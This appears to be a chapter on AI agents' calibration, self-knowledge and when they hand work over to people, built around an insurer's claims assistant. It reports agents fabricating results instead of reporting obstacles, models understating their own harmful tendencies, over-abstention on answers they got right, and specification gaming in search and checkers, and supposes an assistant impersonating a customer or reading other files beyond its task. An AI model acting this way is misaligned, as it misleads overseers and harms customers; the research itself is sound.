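Smaller models seem to be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. On one set of tasks, the forecasts were 13 points too high for GLM-5.2, a large model, and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell, and the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. An insurer that switches to a smaller model to save money should therefore measure the new model's confidence again.

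An accurate judgement is also of little use if the agent does not act on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84%), but it stopped and reported the correct reason without inventing a result in only 26 (41%). The scoring was strict, so some of the gap comes from reports that were nearly right. Still, an insurer cannot assume that an assistant that notices a missing invoice will hand the claim over to a person.

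Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) cut an agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 by rewarding forecasts that matched its results.

### How people compare

How models compare with people depends on the test. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues that asked people and models for forecasts on trivia and on the meaning of hand-drawn pictures. The models separated their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better. Barkan and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that task difficulty affects people's calibration more than models'. They add that a small fraction of people are very well calibrated, and that comparing models with this group might be more informative than comparing them with the average person.

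Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AwarenessBench*, testing 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 abilities grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Metacognition includes matching confidence to results, and self-awareness includes knowing which questions one can answer. They also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students.

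The best model scored 66.8 overall, almost the same as the engineers' average of 66.7, and the median model scored 57.9. Even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model in metacognition (by 18.1%) and self-awareness (by 50.6%), but the median model did better than people in the other two areas.

The gap in self-awareness is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only two abilities. The first is recognising one's own writing, for which Li and colleagues set the human score at 100% after a pilot test. The second is knowing which questions one can answer, and its scoring favours people who find the questions hard. A participant earns a point by saying "yes, I know this" and answering correctly, or by saying "no" and answering wrongly. The questions come from tests designed to be difficult for experts, and someone who can answer only 5% of them would score 95% by always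 saying "no". A fairer comparison would give each group questions that it gets right about half the time.

On the questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a human tester had the lowest calibration error, but the best models came close. The error was about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models differed far more from each other than the best ones did from the tester.

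People usually underestimate how long a task will take them, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents mostly overestimate it. Its main experiments used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An employer's experience of correcting optimistic staff is therefore only a partial guide, because an assistant can be too optimistic about whether it will succeed and too pessimistic about how long the work will take.

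### Is a model's account of its behaviour about itself?

A business may also want to know how its assistant tends to behave. If the insurer asks its assistant how often it would pay a doubtful claim after a customer complained, the assistant will give a fluent answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such answers describe the model that gives them.

The researchers used nine existing tests of behaviour, which covered discrimination, lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and similar tendencies. Each test has many conditions. In the test for giving in to pressure, for example, each condition is a school or university subject. The model answers a question correctly, and a user then insists that another answer is right. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned its correct answers in each subject. They then asked it to predict these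 rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates.

The pool had twelve entries. Six were small or medium-sized models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.7 Plus. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

A positive correlation alone would not prove self-knowledge. A model might have learned from its training text that AI assistants give in more easily on law than on arithmetic, and a prediction based on that pattern would be roughly right for most models, including itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has self-knowledge, its answer about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answer to the general question.

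| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown its results in other conditions | +0.19 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same questions | +0.28 |
| Average of what other models said about themselves, shown the same questions | +0.35 |
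| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

The answers about AI agents in general were at least as accurate as the answers about the model itself (+0.28 against +0.24). The difference could easily be chance, but the interval around it allows at most a very small advantage for the question about the model itself. Other models' statements about themselves were more accurate still, though part of their lead may come from averaging, which cancels out individual errors. In a more direct comparison that avoids this problem, a model's answers correlated with its own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25.

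Naming the model did clearly change the level of the answers. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On a test of knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would give in to pressure 0% of the time in every subject. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of levels after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation, but they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour.

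The study does not prove that models know nothing about themselves. In some tests they had little to know about themselves in particular, because they mostly found the same subjects hard and only about 4% of the reliable variation in their knowledge scores was specific to one model. Most of the variation was model-specific in tests of following a company's rules, so the failure there is stronger evidence of weak self-knowledge. When models could see the exact questions, their self-predictions added a little information beyond the average behaviour of the other models. The largest models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, but the interval is too wide to exclude a modest improvement. Several of the largest models never misbehaved in some of the tests, which left no differences to predict.

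The insurer therefore learns little about its assistant if the assistant says it would never give in to a customer. When direct testing is impossible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using measurements of a similar model or asking about AI agents in general, which removes much of the flattery.

### Evidence for privileged self-knowledge

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which looked for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model itself can use but an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. The researchers asked each model about simple properties of answers it would give, without letting it write the answers first. For example, they might ask for the second character of the model's completion of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would answer "Fuji", the correct response would be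 "u".

Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common result. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage cannot be due to one model simply being better at prediction.

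Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it what its new answers to the test questions would be. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have predicted its old behaviour.

The researchers suggest that the models work out their likely answer internally and then use that answer to predict the property. This would also explain why they could not predict the length of a long reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write, because such texts are too long to work out internally before replying.

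*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that strong results appeared only after special training. It adds that a model may predict itself better than another model does merely because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Llama might learn to predict Llama's behaviour from examples faster than GPT-4o does, without introspecting. More examples did not close the gap in Binder and colleagues' study, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

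Later tests have also had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the effects on the other model's answers as well as the other model did. In another case, a model correctly stated its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that a different model could infer the setting equally well by reading the same text.

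*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to give randomly chosen weights to the features of the options they were comparing. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. The models could not have worked out random weights from common sense, and models without the training could not guess them. But the training may have stored a description of the new preferences, which the models could repeat without observing how they made a decision.

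People's reports about themselves have a similar weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. It describes the evidence for privileged access in models as mixed.

### What could reconcile the findings

Binder and colleagues asked about one short answer, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar think this difference may explain the conflicting results. When a model is about to answer "Fuji", its internal calculations already contain the word, so the model can be trained to report on it. But a rate, such as giving in to 30% of objections on law, is a pattern across many conversations. No single calculation contains it, so the model would need a record of those conversations to report it.

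One of Binder and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. They trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a tendency much like those in the later study. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%, so Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a compatible reading of the earlier results, in which a model can predict itself well because it has access to the concepts it has learned, without being aware of how it processes them.

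The two small models in *Would this change your answer?* fit this pattern less well, since they had no self-advantage even though the questions were about individual answers. Their size may be the reason, as Binder and colleagues found only a tiny advantage in GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested. One experiment could separate these explanations by training two large current models on their own and each other's behaviour, then asking them about both short answers and rates. It would also include the question about AI agents in general and measure the models' behaviour again after training, because training can change it. If the self-advantage appeared for short answers but not for rates, both sets of findings would stand. If it appeared for neither, the 2024 result would probably be specific to the models and training used.

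The insurer's questions are mostly about rates, and for these the record of past behaviour matters more than who reads it. Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its measured results from some conditions and asked it to predict its results in the others. They also gave the same results to Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst. The analyst's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at +0.28, and the model's own predictions at +0.19. An insurer that keeps a record of its assistant's decisions could probably get a forecast at least as good as the assistant's own by giving that record to a different model or a member of staff.

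## Teaching a system to report its limits and hand over

Once the insurer has a forecast for each claim, from the assistant or another model, it has to decide how high the chance of success must be before the assistant may act alone. That threshold depends on how much the insurer gains from a right decision and loses from a wrong one.

### The handover threshold

The 75% threshold in the earlier example assumed that a mistake costs only €15 to put right. It can cost far more, because the customer may complain or go to court. Suppose a correct automatic decision saves the insurer €8 compared with a handover, and a wrong one costs €200. If p is the chance that the decision is right, the average gain from letting the assistant decide is

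8p − 200(1 − p) = 208p − 200

This is positive only if p is greater than 200/208, or 96.2%. Below that, the insurer does better by handing the claim over if its staff decide correctly.

With a threshold this high, even mild overconfidence is expensive. If the assistant reports a 98% chance of success, the insurer expects to gain €3.84 on the claim. If such decisions are right only 90% of the time, the insurer loses €12.80 per claim on average. Most of the forecasts described in the previous section were off by much more than these 8 percentage points.

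The insurer could write these costs into the assistant's instructions and let it decide when to hand over. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this idea on ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They told each model the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 times the reward for a right one, and let it decline to answer. The insurer's costs correspond to a penalty of 25. The models almost never declined, however large the penalty. Telling them to base that decision on their own stated confidence made almost no difference.

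Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices matched their forecasts, but in that experiment the reward and the penalty were always equal. A model may therefore act on its confidence when the two are equal and still fail to raise its confidence cut-off when the penalty for mistakes is larger than the reward.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the model by comparing its stated confidence with the correct cut-off. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, this improved every model's average score when the penalty for wrong answers was high. An insurer can do the same with a line of ordinary code. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The models were so overconfident that many wrong answers still passed the cut-off.

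### Recalibration

The cheapest repair is to correct the confidence afterwards. For this the insurer needs a record of past claims, with the confidence the assistant stated and whether its decision was right. If the assistant was right on 90% of the claims to which it gave 98%, the insurer treats a future 98% as 90%. A common version, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve to the record:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

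Here s is the stated confidence, or a score derived from it, and a and b are the values that best fit past results.

Platt scaling, a simple form of recalibration, cannot improve discrimination, because it keeps the claimed probabilities in the same order as long as its slope a is positive. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches. Those reviews separated successful patches from failed ones so poorly that a well-calibrated forecast is close to the overall success rate of 35% for nearly every patch. Such forecasts are accurate on average but give a business little help in choosing which patches to check.

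A high threshold also takes a lot of data to check. If the assistant was right on 475 of 500 claims in its most confident group, its measured success rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 97%, which includes the threshold. Staff also have to review some of the claims the assistant decided alone. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn the right answer only for the cases they hand over. An insurer with only that information would never find out how accurate the assistant's confident decisions are. The correction also goes out of date if the mix of claims changes or the provider updates the model.

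### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to state better confidence. Ordinary training with rewards gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence, which is the incentive to guess described earlier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome:

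reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while one given with 20% confidence scores −0.04.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, its average score is 0.36 for reporting 60%, 0.27 for reporting 90% and 0.20 for reporting 100%. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

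Some other penalties that favour honest confidence would sometimes make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. The logarithmic penalty used to train classifiers, for example, has no upper limit. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. It could do better by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns exactly 0. Under the squared penalty, that trick also earns 0, but the honest attempt earns an average of 0.25.

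Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions with accompanying paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to detect that information was missing. For comparison, they trained another copy with the ordinary reward, and trained a separate classifier to predict when that copy was right.

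| Method | Right answers | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Unlike recalibration, the new reward also improved discrimination, with almost no loss of accuracy. Instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, without the new reward, lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the model trained with the new reward still had an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, which is far too large for an insurer whose threshold is 96.2%. The separate classifier did nearly as well and leaves the original model unchanged, so it may suit an insurer that rents its model and has a large record of reviewed claims.

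Calibration rewards do not always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt on a 14-billion-weight model, in which average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. One possible reason, noted in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that the model learns only from the confidence values it outputs during this training. If it never outputs 70%, the training cannot reward that value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore treats the reward as the right incentive but not a guarantee, and advises developers to check calibration on data kept out of training.

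Another kind of training builds the threshold into the model. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to answer only when its expected accuracy met a target set by the user, such as 90%. The rewards followed the scoring Kalai and colleagues had proposed, so a stricter target meant a larger penalty for mistakes.

An earlier attempt at this had failed, and He and colleagues traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for several answers to the same question, and divides by the spread of those rewards. If one answer is right and three are wrong, the right one gets +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 or 9. The division therefore removed most of the difference between strict and lax targets. The researchers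 dropped it and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable.

When they raised the accuracy target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target on average. The training covered no target above 90%, and the insurer needs 96.2%.

### Training on the model's own record

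If a model cannot accurately report how it tends to behave, developers could try to train it to do so. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. In a typical training example, the model was given several questions and had to estimate how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate.

The models learned to predict their own behaviour well. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour on new categories of question rose from +0.46 to +0.93. But the training also changed the behaviour they were learning to predict, and it changed Llama's most. A model trained on last month's record may therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training. The insurer would have to measure the assistant's behaviour again after every round of training.

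The gains were also narrow. Training on rates did not consistently improve a model's predictions of how often it would give in to pressure or answer knowledge questions correctly. Blandfort and Pawar also trained on properties of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had. Llama's accuracy on these properties rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. This supports the explanation that a model can learn to report an answer it is about to give without learning how it usually behaves.

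### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any confidence score, even a poor one, into a set of possible decisions that contains the right one at a chosen average rate. It needs past cases with known answers that were not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure.

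Say the insurer has 499 reviewed claims and accepts an error rate of 10%. It gives each claim an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the assistant gave to the right decision. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as its cut-off the one in position

(499 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 450

If the 450th score is 0.7, the insurer keeps every possible decision that the assistant gives a probability of at least 30% on a new claim. If the assistant gives "pay" 85% and "reject" 15%, only "pay" remains and the assistant can act. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both remain and a member of staff takes over.

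*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why this works. If the new claim comes from the same source as the old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 450 is 450/500, or 90%.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right decision with a probability of at least 90% and, if no scores are tied, at most 90.2%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that this probability is an average over both the past claims and the new one. It is not guaranteed for each claim, and it does not hold exactly for a particular sample of past claims. With 499 past claims, the long-run share of sets that contain the right decision will usually be between 87% and 93%.

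The average can also hide a group that the system always gets wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the overall rate is still 90%. For the insurer, group B might be claims in a language the assistant reads badly. The insurer can solve this by setting a separate cut-off for each group it has thought of, but each group needs its own past cases. If a group has fewer than nine and the error allowance is 10%, its sets will contain every possible decision, so the assistant would hand over every claim in the group.

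A less obvious problem is that the error rate can be higher among the claims the assistant decides alone. If the only options are "pay" and "reject", a set with both always contains the right decision. Suppose 400 of 1,000 claims get both options. The 100 errors that the guarantee allows would then all fall among the other 600 claims, an error rate of 16.7%. The insurer can tolerate only 3.8%, so it would have to control the error rate among automatic decisions directly, a separate problem known as selective classification.

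The guarantee holds even if the error scores are random, but the sets then become too large to be useful. The guarantee fails if new claims differ from the old ones, for instance because the insurer has started to cover heat pumps.

### Learning to defer

The 96.2% threshold assumes that staff always decide correctly. Learning to defer instead takes account of how well the person who would receive the case is likely to do. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* credits the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

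Let h be the chance that a member of staff decides the claim correctly, and assume that a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it. The assistant should then decide if

p > h − 8/208

A doubtful claim is worth handing over only if the handler's chance of being right is more than 3.8 percentage points above the system's, because each handover adds €8 of work. With a perfect handler, this gives the original threshold of 96.2%. If staff are right on only 93% of claims with illegible invoices, the threshold for those claims falls to 89.2%.

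To train a rule for when the assistant should hand over to staff, the insurer needs records of past decisions by both, and an independent review of which were right. Some methods train the system and the handover rule together, while others train only the rule and leave the model unchanged, which suits a business that rents its model.

The estimate of h can go out of date, because new staff learn and experienced staff leave or get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses these changes. Staff also have limited time, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the cost of a handover depend on the queue. If a long queue adds €10 to the cost of each handover, the threshold falls from 96.2% to 91.3% (190/208). The assistant should then decide more claims alone, even though it has become no better at them. If the queue is that long every week, the insurer may prefer to hire another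 handler.

### Asking for clarification

Some claims are uncertain only because the customer left something out. If a claim for a broken suitcase gives no date, the assistant might as well ask for it, since a handler would have to.

A single confidence figure does not distinguish an incomplete request from a difficult task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents report two numbers at each step: their confidence in the next action, and how incomplete the request was, from 0 (complete) to 1 (lacking critical details). If the second number was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask the user. To test this, Matsnev removed details such as the colour of a product to buy or the place to put a mug from half of the tasks in two benchmarks.

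When GPT-5.1 reported two numbers instead of one, it asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete household tasks, up from 26%. The share of its questions that concerned incomplete tasks also rose, from 64% to 94%. In the shopping tasks, however, it asked in only about one in ten incomplete tasks with either method.

The extra reporting may reduce task success. Across five models and five benchmarks, average success was 28.6% when agents reported one confidence figure, 27.8% when they also kept a record of their earlier figures, and 27.0% when they reported and recorded both numbers. Each average comes from about 2,500 runs, so the drop of 1.6 points could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's success rate fell much further on simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, but did not fall on the standard household tasks. In runs that failed only with the fuller reporting, Matsnev found agents debating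 at length whether the request was complete and then giving little thought to the action. The insurer could avoid this problem by having a separate program check each claim for missing details before the assistant starts.

### How many handovers are too many?

An assistant that hands over every claim saves no work, even though it makes no mistakes, so the objection that a cautious system is useless is serious, especially if its caution is indiscriminate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer questions and then let them abstain. On a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. Its accuracy rose from 64% on all the questions to about 80% on those where it didn't abstain, but these were only 28% of the total.

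The insurer can see whether the caution is worth its cost by plotting the share of claims the assistant handles against its error rate on those claims. It has the assistant process a sample of claims without acting on them, and experienced handlers decide the same claims. It then sorts the claims by the assistant's confidence, highest first. For each possible cut-off, it counts the claims above the line and the errors among them. The share handled goes on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical one. For an invented sample of 1,000 claims, four points on the curve might look like this:

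| Share of claims handled | Errors | Error rate | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 1.0% | €2,368 |
| 60% | 10 | 1.7% | €2,720 |
| 80% | 30 | 3.8% | €160 |
| 100% | 90 | 9.0% | −€10,720 |

The best of these cut-offs leaves 40% of the claims to staff. A manager who looked only at the average error rate might have the assistant handle 80% of the claims, since the average is still just low enough to break even. But the extra 200 claims contain 20 errors, an error rate of 10%, which cancel nearly all of the saving. The 96.2% threshold therefore has to apply to the least certain claims the assistant handles, not to its average.

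If two systems are drawn on the same plot and one curve is lower at every point, that system makes fewer errors for the same amount of work. When He and colleagues plotted such curves for a larger model, their method and the calibration reward performed about equally well overall. But the model trained with their method could be made more cautious, handling fewer questions with fewer errors, which matters to a business whose mistakes are expensive.

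If the assistant is no more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, the curve is flat, and handing over more claims would take staff time without making the remaining decisions safer. In the invented sample, the curve rises steeply, and handing over 40% of the claims is worthwhile if the insurer spends less than €2,720 per 1,000 claims on running and checking the assistant.

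## How a system finds methods nobody asked for, and when it should only propose them

A confidence cut-off makes the claims assistant hand over claims it may get wrong. It does not stop the assistant from confidently using an effective method that the insurer would have forbidden if anyone had thought of it. The process that produces such methods also produces useful inventions, so an insurer that wants them has to decide which new methods the assistant may use straight away and which it should only propose.

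### Why a search finds unforeseen methods

In computing, a search tries many possible solutions and keeps those with the best scores. Training with rewards is therefore a search over behaviours. An agent also searches while it works, trying one approach after another until one succeeds or it gives up.

The score records the goal, but rarely the conditions people take for granted about how to reach it. A manager who tells a claims handler to get a missing invoice quickly does not add that the handler must not pose as the customer when ringing the garage. A search does not rule out a method that breaks this condition, and the method may score better because it is faster. Anthropic uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter of a model's training but not necessarily its spirit.

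In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when a score depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. The insurer in the earlier example scores its assistant on how many claims it closes within a day. The score doesn't count customers who have to file twice, so nothing in the score keeps their number from rising.

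A longer search makes both good and bad surprises more likely. Suppose one route in 1,000 scores better than the method the insurer had in mind, and one in five of those breaks an unstated condition. If the system tries routes at random, the chances are as follows.

| Routes tried | Chance of finding an acceptable improvement | Chance of finding one that breaks a condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
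| 1,000 | 55% | 18% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |

The search then keeps the route with the highest score, whichever kind it is. Limiting the search to ten routes would prevent nearly all the violations, but also nearly all the inventions.

### An accidental radio and a move in Go

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a well-known early case. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth steadily, to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set the rate. An evolutionary algorithm produced wiring plans for ten transistors, and a computer set up each plan on a real circuit board and scored the output. The algorithm then combined and altered the best plans to make the next generation.

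For any output above 60 swings a second, the score was

score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, and k a constant. The second term is large only if the frequency is steady and close to the target. Layzell included the first term because random circuits almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search no partial successes to select. But the first term rewards any strong output, even noise.

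Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The equipment sampled each output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Everyone involved would have assumed that an oscillator makes its own signal, but the scoring did not require it.

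Even the genuine oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to the instrument measuring them. A method that a search finds in one setting may therefore fail in another, for reasons nobody thought to check.

Although the radio was useless as an oscillator, Bird and Layzell treated it as a discovery because they were interested in how new senses evolve. They considered it only the second device ever to have built its own sensor in something like the way nature does. They point out that tighter constraints would make such circuits easier to understand but would lose the possible advantages of unconventional designs.

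The best-known good surprise came from AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain its design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. One network, trained on human games, suggests promising moves. Another estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a search uses both to explore how the game might continue. The program also improved by playing against itself.

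On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals hardly ever would, and commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind put the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and later the match by four games to one. It could find the move because it searched for ways to win and used imitation of human games only for the first suggestions.

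The rules of Go state every condition on winning, and AlphaGo could only make legal moves, so Move 37 could not break an unspoken condition, however strange it looked. Its strangeness was also not evidence that it was a good move. In the fourth game, Lee won after playing a move that AlphaGo had also rated as very unlikely, and several of AlphaGo's odd replies were bad.

### Checkers that make novelty safe to accept

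Outside games, a developer can sometimes build a checker that serves the same purpose as a game's rules. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that combines language models with such a checker. The models propose changes to a computer program. The checker runs and scores each new version, and the system bases further proposals on the best ones. The system can work even when most proposals are useless, because the checker discards them.

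One result was a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the tables contain complex numbers. Anyone can confirm that it works by checking the algebra, without trusting the system or knowing how it found the method.

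AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for distributing jobs among the computers in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Nobody can prove a rule like this correct with algebra, so Google tested it in a simulator on past workloads before using it. Google also valued that engineers could read the resulting code. This is closer to the insurer's position, since the insurer can also test a new method on old claims.

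A checker catches only the faults it tests for. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on many mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited gaps in their checkers instead of solving the problem. Suppose a solution must be a curve that never falls below zero, and the checker tests it at 1,000 points. Like the circuit that was steady for two milliseconds, a curve found by search can pass the test and still fail the requirement, because it dips below zero between those points.

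Computer-checked proofs are the strictest case. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the solution proves the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A program checked that every step follows from the previous ones, so mathematicians could accept the result before they understood the idea behind it.

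People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the program cannot check whether it is the one they wanted. This theorem covers only blowup "under a smooth outside force". Blowup without an outside force needed another proof, which Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released in November, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The program also does not check how the agents got their method. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

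An insurer can use a program to check that an invoice adds up and that a payment is within the policy's limit, but it has no program to check whether the assistant treated a customer fairly. It therefore needs another way to judge most new methods.

### Inventions, violations and extensions

Suppose the assistant has to judge whether a dent justifies a new car door. It starts using the number plate in the customer's photograph as a ruler, since a European plate is 52 centimetres wide. If the plate is 1,040 pixels wide and the dent 300, the dent is about 15 centimetres across, provided both are at roughly the same distance and angle. The method is new but stays within the task, because the assistant uses a photograph it already had to examine, contacts nobody, and produces the same kind of decision as before. The method may be inaccurate, but the insurer can check by testing it on old claims.

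Suppose an invoice is missing and the assistant emails the garage in the customer's name to get it. The aim is still to settle the claim, and the insurer may have given the assistant permission to write to garages. But the method breaks an unwritten condition that the assistant must not pretend to be someone else. A test on old claims would not reveal this problem, and might show that the method settles claims faster.

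Third, the assistant may extend the task itself. Earlier, the assistant compared invoices across customers and exposed a garage that bills the same repair twice. The discovery is valuable, but the insurer had asked for a decision on one claim. Reading other customers' files to investigate a garage is a different job, and it raises new questions about data protection and about what happens to a garage that the assistant wrongly suspects. If the assistant then reopened old claims or wrote to the affected customers, it would extend the task further.

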